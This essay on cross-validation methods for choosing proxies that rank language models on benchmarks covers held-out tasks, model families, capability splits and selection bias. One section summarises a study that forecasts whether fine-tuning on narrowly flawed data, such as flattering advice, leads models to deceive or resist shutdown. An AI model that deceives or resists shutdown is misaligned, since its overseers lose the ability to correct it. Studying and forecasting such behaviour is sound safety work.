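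One drawback of holding out whole blocks is that three folds give only three results, so one odd block can move the average a lot. The blocks also differ in size. If ρ is 0.8 on every task except USACO, where it is 0.5, the average is 0.75 over tasks but 0.70 over blocks, and neither is obviously the right one to report. The folds aren't equally hard either, since holding out the multiple-choice block leaves three tasks for selecting the proxy and holding out USACO leaves five. A low score on the multiple-choice block could mean that the proxy doesn't transfer to that format, or that three tasks weren't enough to choose it well. Comparing that fold with other folds that also leave three tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

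Whether to hold out blocks of related tasks depends on what the proxy is for. A team should hold out blocks if it wants to predict results on a benchmark unlike any it has. If it wants to predict results on next year's AIME, it should leave HMMT in when holding out AIME, because it will have this year's results from both when it makes the prediction. In either case, the team should settle the grouping before looking at the results, because several groupings are defensible and it could otherwise pick the one with the highest score.

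Related data on both sides of a split can also change which method looks best. Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, studied models that predict the efficiency of solar cells from a database of 23,620 devices, of which 62% share their exact description with at least one other. Under the evaluation setup of the best published model, a lookup table that recalled matching devices had an average error of 2.934 percentage points, against 2.936 for that model. They then refitted seven models on repeated splits. Two random splits ranked the seven in nearly the same order, with a median ρ of 0.86, but the median ρ between the rankings from a random split and a split that held out whole institutions was -0.25. The reordering made little difference to accuracy, since on one such split the errors of all seven were within 0.1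 points of each other. But random splits would not have helped a researcher pick the best model for a new laboratory.

### New configurations and new tasks

Johnson and Abshire (2026) make the same comparison with whole tasks in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, a study of AI agents that operate microscopes. They recorded 1,949 runs of 105 agent configurations on 53 tests, which ranged from moving one part of the instrument to planning and carrying out a full scan. A configuration is a set of design choices, such as the language model, the number of agents and how many documents the agent looks up. They trained two predictors of whether a run would pass and scored them by AUC, the probability that a predictor rates a random passing run above a random failing one (0.5 for guessing).

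| What the researchers held out | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Whole configurations | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Whole tests | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The random forest predicted well for new configurations and barely better than chance for new tests, but its predictors included the test's identity only when the researchers held out configurations. Test identity was the strongest predictor. Many simple tests passed under nearly every configuration and many long ones failed, so the forest could get a good AUC by learning which tests were easy, which doesn't help anyone choose a configuration. The forest may therefore never have ranked configurations well, and the drop to 0.55 may be only weak evidence that a good ranking failed to transfer. To check this, the researchers would need to measure how well it ranked configurations within each test.

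Removing the tests that almost every configuration passed didn't materially improve the result on new tests. The data are also uneven because not every configuration ran on every test and the software changed during the study. Johnson and Abshire conclude that the benchmark is good for comparing configurations directly but can't provide a single ranking that holds for any new task. They suggest giving future predictors a description of the task, such as how many tools it needs and whether it involves image analysis.

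This may be why Patel and colleagues' proxies did so much better on new tasks. Their metrics come from solutions to the new task's problems and so carry information about that task, while the microscopy predictors had only the agent's settings.

### Why pooled predictions give biased scores

The microscopy AUC compares runs from different tests with each other, and so rewards knowledge of which tests are easy. Pooling predictions from different folds can also bias a score downwards. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, trace this to simple arithmetic. If $N$ values have the average $\mu$, and a fold holds out the value $y_j$, the average of the rest is

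$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{N\mu - y_j}{N-1}.$$

Holding out a high or low value moves the average of the remaining training data away from that value. Many predictors pull their predictions towards this average, especially when the signal is weak, so they predict slightly too low for high values and slightly too high for low ones.

The invented matrix of five models and three tasks shows what this does to tasks. Suppose that someone predicts each model's score on a held-out task as its average score on the other two:

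| Held-out task | Actual average score | Average prediction | ρ within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 61.0 | 49.7 | 0.6 |
| Science | 56.0 | 52.2 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 43.4 | 58.5 | -0.3 |

The hardest task gets the highest predictions and the easiest gets the lowest. If we correlate all 15 predictions with the 15 scores, ρ is only 0.09. If we compute ρ within each task and then average, it is 0.37. Patel and colleagues use the second method, which isn't affected by predictions that are too high or too low for a whole task, because those errors don't change the ranking of models on that task.

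The bias can be large when there is little to learn. Austin and colleagues ran leave-one-out on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, and logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, which depend less on the average, both got 0.48. The effect is often small with real data. In four published medical analyses, correcting for it raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021. The correction removes one more item from each training set, with the opposite label to the held-out item, so that every training set has the same balance of labels. The bias also makes heavily regularized models look worse than they are, so choosing a setting like the $C$ in RankSVM by pooled leave-one-out scores can be misleading.

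Leave-one-model-out tests can have the same problem. In the PACE study by Song and colleagues, each of the 14 models is predicted in a different fold, so a correlation across the models pools predictions from different folds. The reported ρ of 0.81 may therefore be too low, though probably only slightly, because the bias shrinks as the signal gets stronger.

Ranking within tasks doesn't remove every effect of this kind. In the example with the invented proxies P and Q, the rule was to pick the one with the higher average ρ on the held-in tasks. P and Q are exactly tied over all three tasks, so holding out a task where P is better leaves Q ahead on the others, and vice versa. The rule therefore picked the worse proxy for the held-out task in every fold and scored 0.30, when choosing at random would have averaged 0.57. Holding out two of the three tasks gives 0.43. The problem is worst when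 the leading candidates are nearly tied, and it tends to make the estimate too low.

### Six benchmarks as a sample

Six benchmarks can't provide much information about benchmarks in general, even with a perfect procedure. The linear ranker's average ρ on the six ranges from 0.73 to 0.88. If they were a random sample from a large population of benchmarks, with roughly normal results, a 95% interval for the population average would run from about 0.73 to 0.89. The interval for a single new benchmark would be much wider, from about 0.61 to the maximum of 1. This wider interval is more relevant to a team with one new benchmark to predict.

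All six benchmarks have an average ρ above 0.7. But if 39% of the benchmarks in the population fell below 0.7, a random six would still all be above it 5% of the time, so this result can't rule out a failure rate that high. If related benchmarks rise and fall together, leaving only three independent blocks, the failure rate that can't be ruled out rises to 63%.

These calculations are optimistic because the six benchmarks weren't drawn at random. Patel and colleagues picked well-known, difficult reasoning benchmarks whose answers a program can check, so their results are weak evidence about other kinds of benchmark. Strengthening that evidence would require more tasks, preferably of different kinds, rather than more folds or more draws of models.

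Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 models on 163 tasks from 27 datasets, and split both the models and the tasks at random. From a new model's answers to just 16 questions, their best method predicted its accuracy on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. Predictions tended to improve when the same number of questions came from more tasks, which is a reason to prefer variety in the held-in set as well.

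But that is an easier kind of transfer than the one Patel and colleagues test. In each split, the held-out tasks are new only for the ten test models, because the method already has the other 55 models' answers to the questions in them. The 163 tasks also come from only 27 datasets, about six per dataset, so a random split will often hold out a task but keep in others closely related to it. Holding out whole datasets would fix this and still leave 27 units. If a proxy succeeded on all 27, and they were an independent random sample, the highest failure rate that the results couldn't rule out would fall from 39% to about 11%.

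## Testing on unseen models, new families and stronger models

Holding out tasks settles only half of the split, because every score in the matrix belongs to a model as well as a task. Crossing the two gives four kinds of cell:

| | Held-in task | Held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| Seen model | Used to choose the proxy | Tests transfer to a new task |
| Unseen model | Tests transfer to a new model | Tests both kinds of transfer at once |

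Ranking next month's models on a benchmark that nobody has run requires evidence from the bottom right cell. In each run of the study by Patel and colleagues, only 14 of the 36 test scores come from that cell. The other 22 belong to models whose scores on other benchmarks were used to choose the proxy.

### The pairs behind a ranking of 18 models

A ranking is a set of comparisons between models, so it helps to count pairs as well as scores. With 11 seen models and seven unseen ones, the 153 pairs divide like this:

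| Pair of models | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both seen | 55 | 36% |
| One seen, one unseen | 77 | 50% |
| Both unseen | 21 | 14% |

Park and Marcotte (2012) drew the same distinction in *Flaws in evaluation schemes for pair-input computational predictions*, which concerns methods that make predictions about pairs, such as whether two proteins interact. Accuracy can depend heavily on whether both, one or neither of the proteins appeared in the training pairs, so a single overall accuracy figure can be misleading.

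The same could happen here. Suppose a ranker orders 88% of the seen pairs correctly, 80% of the mixed pairs and 66% of the unseen pairs. Its overall decision accuracy is 81%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.81, but its accuracy for someone comparing two new models is only 66%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones may be much closer together, but the published average doesn't separate the three kinds of pairs.

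The researchers never used any model's score on a held-out task to choose the proxy, so the result still supports a claim about new tasks. A proxy chosen using some models' scores on four benchmarks can rank a population that includes those models on two other benchmarks. This is useful to a team with a settled list of models and a new benchmark.

But the reply doesn't defend the claim about new models. Patel and colleagues introduce the experiment by asking whether a proxy can generalise to both held-out tasks and unseen models. A model that does well on AIME tends to do well on GPQA too, so the seen models' scores on held-in tasks help predict their scores on held-out ones. A ranker with 80 weights could learn features that identify the better models among the 11, and those features would still help on GPQA but might not help with a model that wasn't used in the fitting.

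Scoring on all 18 models also makes it harder to interpret the sweep in which the researchers varied the share of models used for selection. At 20%, or about four models, only six of the 153 pairs contain two seen models, and 91 contain two unseen models. At 90%, or about 16 models, 120 pairs contain two seen models and just one contains two unseen models. The ranker does better as the share rises, but the sweep can't show how much of the gain comes from having more scores to learn from and how much from an easier test.

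The researchers could fix this by reusing their existing runs and computing ρ among the seven unseen models alone. Each result would be noisy, because the standard deviation of ρ for a random ranking is 0.41 with seven models, compared with 0.24 with 18. Averaging over many draws would reduce the noise, though by less than if the draws didn't overlap.

### Relatives on both sides of the split

Ranking only the unseen models may still be too easy a test if they are chosen at random. Nine of the 18 models have a Qwen3 base and only seven models are left out, so every unseen Qwen3-based model has at least two relatives among the seen ones. Across all families, an unseen model shares its base with a seen one about 79% of the time, or 85% if the five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also count as relatives of each other. Only OLMo-3-32B-Think and SmolLM3-3B never have a seen relative when they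 are left out, because each is the only member of its family.

Models in the same family often share a tokenizer, training data and some of their post-training. A ranker could therefore learn a trait of one family, such as spreading probability over more tokens, and use it to rank other models in that family. This would look like transfer to new models, but it would fail on a family that was absent from the ranker's training data.

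Holding out whole families tests for this:

1. Before looking at any results, sort the models into groups of relatives. Decide whether a shared base, a shared teacher or a shared developer is enough to make two models relatives.
2. Hold out one group, or several small groups together, along with the held-out tasks.
3. Choose the proxy using only the other groups' scores on the held-in tasks.
4. Rank the held-out models on each held-out task, and compute ρ among those models alone.
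5. Repeat for every group, and report the separate results as well as the average.

Nine of the 18 models are built on Qwen3 and nine on other bases. Holding out either half along with two tasks leaves 36 scores for choosing the proxy and gives 36 pairs of unseen models for the test. The non-Qwen3 half is the more informative test because it mixes five base families, which is closer to the choice a practitioner faces. The Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, so ranking them by size alone would probably work well. Holding out one small family at a time wouldn't work, because one or two models give almost nothing to rank.

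Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, held out model families on a related problem, predicting a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small subset of the questions. They use other models' full results to choose the subset and fit the prediction. Their method, mRMR++, picks questions that are informative about the total score and don't duplicate each other, then combines the answers with a form of regression. When they held out every member of a model's family, the gap between the best methods narrowed, but mRMR++ generally stayed ahead. The experiment used the same benchmark for fitting and prediction, so it doesn't test transfer to new benchmarks.

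### Stronger models

The models that people most want to forecast are often better than any they have scores for. A capability split imitates this by choosing the proxy on weaker models and testing it on the strongest. (Splitting by release date is a close relative, and the developers of BenchPress, which fills in missing benchmark scores, tested it on newly released models.)

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions, on 19 benchmarks. The methods worked best when the new model resembled models with known scores. When the new model was more accurate than all of those models, no existing method consistently beat the simplest approach of averaging the model's scores on randomly chosen questions.

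Bowyer and colleagues repeated this kind of test with seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard of 448 models. They used 30 models with known scores and a tenth of the questions. In the ordinary version, the 30 models cover the whole range of ability. In the harder versions, all 30 come from the weakest 70% or 50%, and the test models are the top 30%. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

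| Method | Ordinary split | Weakest 70% to top 30% | Weakest 50% to top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.93 | 8.58 | 11.36 |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.57 |
| Average of random questions | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.82 |

mRMR++ has the smallest error on the ordinary split but by far the largest of these four methods on the capability splits. Someone who chose a method by testing it on a random sample of models would pick mRMR++, and when a much stronger model came out, their errors would be about three times as large as if they had used random questions. Random questions and AIPW also gave the best rankings of the top models.

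The last row is a control. Averaging random questions makes no use of the other models, so its error should change only if the test models are harder to score. Its error rises by only 0.3 points, so almost all of the increase for mRMR++ comes from relying on weaker models. Bowyer and colleagues had already seen a milder form of the problem on the ordinary split, where their predictions were too low for the best models and too high for the worst. They advise against using a subset of questions on models much better or worse than those used to pick it, since such a model may pass or fail every question.

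AIPW, which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt introduced for this situation, still works because it relies less on the weaker models. It starts from the new model's average on a random sample of questions and uses the weaker models only to adjust for any difference in difficulty between the sample and the remaining questions. Suppose the new model scores 70% on a random tenth of the benchmark, and a regression on the other models' results predicts that it would get 72% on the sample and 68% on the rest. The sample therefore looks four points easier than the rest, so the estimate is 70 - 0.9 × 4 = 66.4%, where 0.9 is the share of questions outside the sample.

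These results don't apply directly to the proxies of Patel and colleagues, which need no benchmark answers from the new model and predict only its rank. But their rankers learn from other models' scores. Patel and colleagues drew those models at random, so the 0.81 doesn't measure how well the rankers would do on models stronger than any they had learned from. The existing matrix would allow a rough test, such as choosing the proxy on the weakest 12 models and using it to rank the other six.

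A low ρ in such a test would be hard to interpret, because strong models have similar scores, which makes them harder to tell apart. If scores and proxy values follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.81 over the whole population, it falls to about 0.58 within the top 30%, even if the proxy works equally well at every level. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline on the same six models. Loss on web text would be suitable, since nobody fitted it to the weaker models' scores.

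### Leaving out a model size

Extrapolation is less of a problem when the models differ in fewer ways. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of one design in six sizes on the same web text. They fitted a formula that predicts performance from a model's size, the amount of text it trained on and the amount of text it can search while answering. They mainly predicted perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

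They tested the formula in two ways. Holding out single combinations of size and training amount gave an average error of 6.29%. Holding out every model of one size raised it to 10.96%. The errors by size show where the increase comes from:

| Size held out | Average error |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 33.4% |
| 136 million | 8.0% |
| 233 million | 5.8% |
| 728 million | 5.7% |
| 1 billion | 6.0% |
| 3 billion | 5.3% |

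Without the smallest size, the average is 6.1%, about the same as in the easier test. The formula contains the term $A(N/10^9)^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. An error of 0.1 in $\alpha$ changes this term by about 10% at 3 billion parameters but by about 42% at 30 million, so a small mistake in fitting the larger models causes a large error for the smallest. The 30-million-parameter models also gained the most from searching, and their results were especially noisy on three of the nine benchmarks, including StrategyQA, where the error was 93.5%.

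Only two of the six tests involve extrapolation, since the other four sizes have neighbours on both sides. These two tests give the worst and best results. A team that wants to forecast a larger model can focus on the 5.3% and mostly ignore the 33.4%, although a single step from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters is weak evidence about bigger jumps.

Singh and colleagues also fitted the formula to error rates on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and leaving out a size hurt this fit more. The average relative error of the predictions rose from 6.30% to 16.90%. Much of the increase comes from one benchmark, SciQ, where it rose from 17% to 52%. Without SciQ, the average rose from 4.1% to 9.9%. Relative error can be large even when the prediction is only slightly off, if models rarely fail on the benchmark. Even so, with the same models and the same kind of split, the effect of leaving out a size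 differs considerably depending on which score the formula has to predict.

Patel and colleagues tested upward extrapolation on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten benchmarks. The average error was 2.4 percentage points using their proxies, 5.9 using loss on web text and 5.5 using training compute. The proxies gave the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks. This is encouraging for forecasting a later version of the same model, but forecasting a stronger model from another developer, with different data and post-training, is a much bigger step.

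### Both axes at once in Alignment Forecasting

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) hold out stronger models and new datasets together. They study fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. Fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the user, can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, and they try to forecast this before any fine-tuning.

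Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting shutdown. The answer is yes if fine-tuning the model on the dataset significantly increases how often it picks the misaligned option in 200 multiple-choice questions, by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The datasets play the role that tasks play elsewhere:

| | 20 training datasets | 3 validation datasets | 9 test datasets |
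|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weaker models | 2,336 questions for fitting | Design choices | Not used for fitting or testing |
| 5 strongest models | Not used | Not used | 426 questions for testing |

Chen and colleagues ranked the models by a public index of general ability, so the split doesn't depend on the outcomes they wanted to predict.

Their forecaster uses logistic regression to combine four numbers. The first is how often that kind of misbehaviour emerged in the training runs. The next two come from language models that inspect the dataset and rate how consistently it pushes towards that misbehaviour and how strongly it pushes towards any misbehaviour. The last is how often the model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

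On the 426 test questions, the forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the microscopy study, and guessing scores 0.5. The best of 17 leading language models that read the materials and gave a probability reached 0.653. Three of the 17 reached 0.72 to 0.76 when they could also see the results of weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset. The weaker models' results come from the top right cell of the table, where only the dataset is new. Even with this information, the language models scored below the forecaster, which had no results from the test datasets.

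The researchers chose the type of forecaster by leaving out one training model at a time, which imitates forecasting an unfamiliar model. Logistic regression came out narrowly first, with an AUROC of 0.80. It also did best on the strong test models, with 0.79 against 0.74 to 0.77 for flexible methods such as gradient boosting. Choosing by score on the validation datasets, which involve only the weaker models, would have favored the flexible methods, which reached up to 0.95 there against 0.92 for logistic regression. The split used to make a choice should therefore hold out the same kind of thing as the final test, which in this case is models.

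To check that the result didn't depend on one split, Chen and colleagues drew 200 random splits that held out both models and datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. A two-way cross-validation, which predicts every question with its model and dataset both held out, again gave 0.801. The strongest models were therefore no harder to forecast than models picked at random.

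Chen and colleagues give a less impressive explanation for this result than successful extrapolation to stronger models. Three of the four numbers the forecaster uses are the same for every model. For a given dataset and kind of misbehaviour, only the model's earlier rate of misaligned answers differs between models, and on its own that rate has an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than guessing. The forecaster mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is, so replacing the models makes little difference to it. This is fine for screening datasets, but since the purpose of an evaluation proxy is to rank models, the result is weak support for using the forecaster to predict which of several models will go wrong.

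The test items are also less new than they seem from the split. Four of the five strong models have a close relative in the training set. For example, GPT-4.1 is a test model, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano are training models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 comes from a developer with no model in the training set. Six of the nine test datasets are versions of one corpus, UltraChat, with different amounts of flattery mixed in. The same 16 kinds of misbehaviour appear in both the training and test sets. A forecast based only on how common each kind is gets an AUROC of 0.713, but it can't distinguish the datasets that will cause a given kind from those that won't. The full forecaster makes that distinction with an average AUROC of 0.792 within each kind.

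Chen and colleagues also found one small leak. They set the threshold for a "yes" by fine-tuning each model on six harmless datasets, one of which, on health, was also a test dataset. Recomputing the thresholds without it changed eight of the 426 answers and moved the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.799 for a version of the forecaster fitted without the validation data. The leak barely affected the result, but it shows that labels can share data across a split even when the split keeps the predictor's own data separate.

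### The two-way procedure

Two-way cross-validation can be applied to any score matrix:

1. Sort the models into groups and the tasks into groups, keeping relatives together on both sides.
2. Pick one group of models and one group of tasks. The block of scores where they meet is the test set.
3. Choose the proxy using only scores that involve neither group. Make any other choices, such as the type of ranker, with an inner split that also holds out both models and tasks.
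4. Rank the held-out models on each held-out task, and compute ρ within that task.
5. Repeat for every combination of a model group and a task group, then average.

Splitting the 18 models into three groups of six and the six benchmarks into three pairs gives nine folds. Each fold uses 48 scores to choose the proxy and 12 to test it. It ignores the other 48, which involve a held-out model or a held-out benchmark but not both. Each score is in the test set of exactly one fold.

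The stricter test would leave slightly more data for selection than the 44 scores that Patel and colleagues used, so the rankers would still have enough. The results would be noisier, because each group of six models has only 15 pairs, and the three groups together cover 45 of the 153 possible pairs on each task. Repeating the procedure with other groupings would cover more pairs. Ranking all 18 models together would not be a good solution, because their proxy values would come from different rankers and might not be on the same scale.

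Whether a test should ignore the mixed scores depends on which scores a user will have when making predictions. Owen and Perry (2009) keep them in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* to decide how many underlying factors a table of numbers contains. They hold out the block where some rows and columns meet and predict it from everything else, including the rest of those rows and columns. Ye and colleagues (2023) also kept the mixed scores in their BIG-bench split. Keeping them suits someone filling gaps in an existing table. A new model often has a few published scores on old benchmarks, so a test can reasonably let the predictor use those. To imitate a benchmark that nobody has run, the test should leave out every model's score on the held-out benchmark.

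The same grid can include a capability split, with the six strongest models as one group. The three folds that hold out this group test the proxy on stronger models and new tasks together. Their results are worth reporting separately, because the other six folds include the strongest models in the data used to choose the proxy.

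## Choosing a proxy on the benchmarks used to report it

Holding out tasks and models works only if nobody uses the held-out scores to make a choice. Suppose Patel and colleagues had ranked their 80 candidate metrics by average ρ on all six benchmarks and then reported the winner's average. That average would probably overestimate the winner's ρ on a seventh benchmark, because a metric can come first partly through luck that won't carry over.

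### The best of 80 worthless metrics

The effect is easiest to calculate for metrics unrelated to the scores. With $n$ models, the ρ of such a metric averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.24 for 18 models. If ρ is roughly normal, the highest of 80 independent values will on average be 2.43 standard deviations above zero, so the best of 80 unrelated metrics would have a ρ of about 0.59 on one benchmark. The exact figure is slightly lower because ρ can't exceed 1. Averaging each metric's ρ over six unrelated benchmarks divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{6}$, which lowers the expected ρ of the best metric to 0.24.

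Neither the metrics nor the benchmarks are independent. The 80 metrics come from only ten token-level ones, so many are near-duplicates, and there are fewer chances for one to score well by luck. Related benchmarks make luck matter more. If a metric happens to put the strong models first on one mathematics contest, it will probably do so on another, so averaging the two removes little of the luck. The table gives the winner's expected ρ in several cases. "Closely related" means that a worthless metric's ρ values on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.8.

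| | One task | Six unrelated tasks | Six closely related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 independent metrics | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 10 independent metrics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Searching over more candidate proxies raises the best score that chance alone can produce. If researchers can combine three of the 80 metrics, each with a positive or negative coefficient, the winner's average over six unrelated tasks rises from 0.24 to about 0.41.

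Holding out tasks doesn't fully solve the problem if the test reuses the same models. Suppose researchers choose among 80 independent, worthless metrics using 11 models and four closely related tasks, then test the winner on another related task with all 18 models. The winner would still have a ρ of roughly 0.4, because the 11 models used to choose it are also in the test. On the seven unseen models alone, its ρ would average zero. This case is extreme, since the real metrics overlap and take different values on each benchmark, but it is another reason to report ρ separately for the unseen models.

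### The gap between oracle and cross-validated results

Patel and colleagues also report an oracle setting, in which they use all 108 scores both to choose the proxy and to test it. Here are the results next to the cross-validated ones:

| Benchmark | One metric, oracle | One metric, cross-validated | Three metrics, oracle | Three metrics, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
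| GPQA | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| HMMT | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| USACO | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The average gaps are 0.08 for one metric and 0.10 for three, but optimistic bias explains only part of them. In each cross-validated run, the researchers had only 44 scores to choose with, so they probably chose worse proxies as well as getting less biased estimates. If they used all six benchmarks to choose three metrics, then ranked the same 18 models on a seventh benchmark of the same kind, a reasonable guess for ρ would be between 0.78 and 0.88.

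Patel and colleagues attribute the three-metric gap to the difficulty of finding the right triplet without the target task's scores, and suggest that better selection procedures could close part of it. Such procedures could plausibly close the part caused by having less data, but none can close the part caused by optimism, because the proxy never had that accuracy on new benchmarks. One way to estimate the two parts would be to hold out a single benchmark and choose the proxy using the 90 scores of all 18 models on the other five. Most of the gap would come from a shortage of data if ρ rose close to 0.88, and from optimism if it stayed near 0.78.

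The oracle's choice of metrics also shows how unstable the larger search is. Its three metrics are entropy weighted by expert disagreement, margin weighted towards tokens where the model is confident, and top-5 accuracy weighted towards common tokens. Only the last is among the two metrics that the cross-validated runs picked most often. That metric has a negative coefficient, so if two models are equal on the other two metrics, the one that agrees more with the expert on common tokens ranks lower. The paper interprets the negative sign as a penalty on models whose agreement is mostly on easy tokens. This may be right, but the researchers offered this interpretation after the search had picked the sign, and a search over so many combinations can produce such signs by chance.

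### Choices made outside the folds

Patel and colleagues choose the metrics again in every fold, but they made some other choices once, for all folds.

One choice was to use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution. The paper doesn't report which benchmarks were used to find that this worked better. If they were the same six, every held-out benchmark helped to set the length. The effect is probably small if only two or three lengths were tried. Selecting the length and the metric together within each fold would avoid the problem. With four lengths and 80 metrics, each fold would have 320 candidates.

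Dropping the nineteenth model because of its erratic scores was another such choice. A single model can change the result a lot. If a proxy has a ρ of 0.81 on 18 models, adding a nineteenth that the proxy ranks fifth and the benchmark ranks seventeenth lowers ρ to about 0.7. Reporting the result with and without the dropped model would show how much the exclusion matters.

They also compared four rankers on the held-out benchmarks and put the best result in the abstract. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple argument for why this tends to flatter the winner. Suppose $k$ methods are equally good, and each one's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the estimates are independent, the probability that the best one is too high is

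$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k,$$

which is 94% for four methods. In this case the damage is slight. The single metric trails by 0.27, which is far too much for luck to explain, and the two versions of RankSVM tie at 0.81. Even if each average had an independent error of 0.05, picking the better of two equally good rankers would add only about 0.03, and their errors are probably similar because they share the same models and tasks.

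Researchers can make the same mistake when they choose questions instead of metrics. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, shortened 15 benchmarks to 35% of their questions. One of their criteria penalised questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger model in the same family did not. They computed the criteria from 11 models, then ranked mostly the same models on the full and shortened tests. The rankings agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.93, but some of that agreement comes from the selection itself, since they favoured questions on which the larger models do better. They also checked three models they hadn't used in the selection, whose ranks changed by one place on average. But those three scored 47%, 31% and 4% on the full tests, so almost any set of questions would put them in the right order.

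### Two more experiments with the same 80 metrics

Patel and colleagues were less careful about selection when they ranked the 25 DataDecide corpora. They based the true ranking on the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They computed every metric for every corpus and small model size, and report that their "best proxy metric" has a decision accuracy above 0.85. They describe no held-out corpora or benchmarks for this experiment, so they appear to have chosen the metric using the same ranking they used to report its accuracy.

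Luck alone can't explain a result this high, so the library clearly contains information about which corpora are better. Because a worthless metric's decision accuracy on 25 corpora has a standard deviation of about 0.07, the best of 80 such metrics would get about 0.67.

The advantage over other methods is less certain. Patel and colleagues compare their winner with rBridge and with the small models' own benchmark accuracy, which needs about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. The winner was selected from 80 metrics, but neither alternative was selected this way. Suppose ten of the metrics would each order 80% of pairs correctly over a much larger set of corpora. With only 25 corpora, each estimate has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the ten would appear to order about 87% correctly. The real errors are surely related,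 which shrinks the boost, but it could still account for part of a narrow lead. A fair test would choose the metric on 13 corpora and report its accuracy on the 66 pairs formed by the other 12.

The same paper has a better design for forecasting a metric's value later in training. The researchers had measurements from a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at different points in its training. For each benchmark they did the following:

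1. Take the first half of the early checkpoints and fit a curve of the form $a - bt^{-c}$ to each metric, where $t$ is the training step.
2. Extend the curves to the second half of the early checkpoints, and keep the metric with the smallest error.
3. Refit that metric's curve to all the early checkpoints.
4. Forecast the metric's value at a much later checkpoint.

In one version, the early checkpoints covered 350,000 steps and the late one was at step 1.3 million. The average error across six benchmarks was 3% of the metric's range during training. The researchers did not use the late checkpoint to choose the metric, so this error does not have the selection problem in the corpus experiment. They used the same method to choose the metrics for their accuracy forecasts on ten easier benchmarks. They still had to decide where to split the early checkpoints and how many to include.

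### Nested cross-validation

Splitting the held-in data again, as in the checkpoint forecasts, is the idea behind *nested cross-validation*. An inner set of splits makes the choices and an outer set scores them. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the method to the statistician Mervyn Stone, and notes that researchers have tended to report the winning model's selection score as its performance. For the 18 models and six benchmarks, it could work like this:

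1. Hold out two benchmarks and a group of models.
2. List every option that is still open, such as the type of ranker, the number of tokens and the value of $C$ in RankSVM.
3. Leave out one of the four remaining benchmarks, along with some of the remaining models. Fit each option on the other three benchmarks and compute ρ on the scores left out. Do this for all four benchmarks.
4. Keep the option with the highest average ρ, and refit it on all four benchmarks.
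5. Test this one proxy on the held-out models and benchmarks.
6. Repeat for all 15 pairs of benchmarks and every group of models, and average the results.

The team would then run steps 2 to 4 on the whole matrix to get the proxy it will use. The average from step 6 estimates how well this procedure works, and different outer folds may pick different options. Four rankers and three token lengths give 12 options, so each outer fold takes 48 inner fits and one refit. None of these fits requires running a language model again if the team has saved the token-level statistics. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, uses the same arrangement with five inner and five outer folds to predict scores on economic benchmarks.

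Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on random datasets, each with 40 samples and 6,000 features per sample. They split the samples into two classes that did not differ, so the true error of any classifier was 50%. When they tuned a classifier by ordinary cross-validation and kept the setting with the lowest error, that error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. For the first type, it was below 30% on nearly a fifth of the datasets. Nested cross-validation gave an estimate of 54.2%.

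They attribute the extra 4.2 points to training on 39 samples in each fold instead of 40. That can't be the reason, because the data were random and an extra sample would teach the classifier nothing. A more likely cause is the leave-one-out bias that Austin and colleagues describe. The two classes had 20 samples each, so leaving one sample out always put its class in the minority in the training data. A team that nests its choices should still check how it pools predictions across the outer folds.

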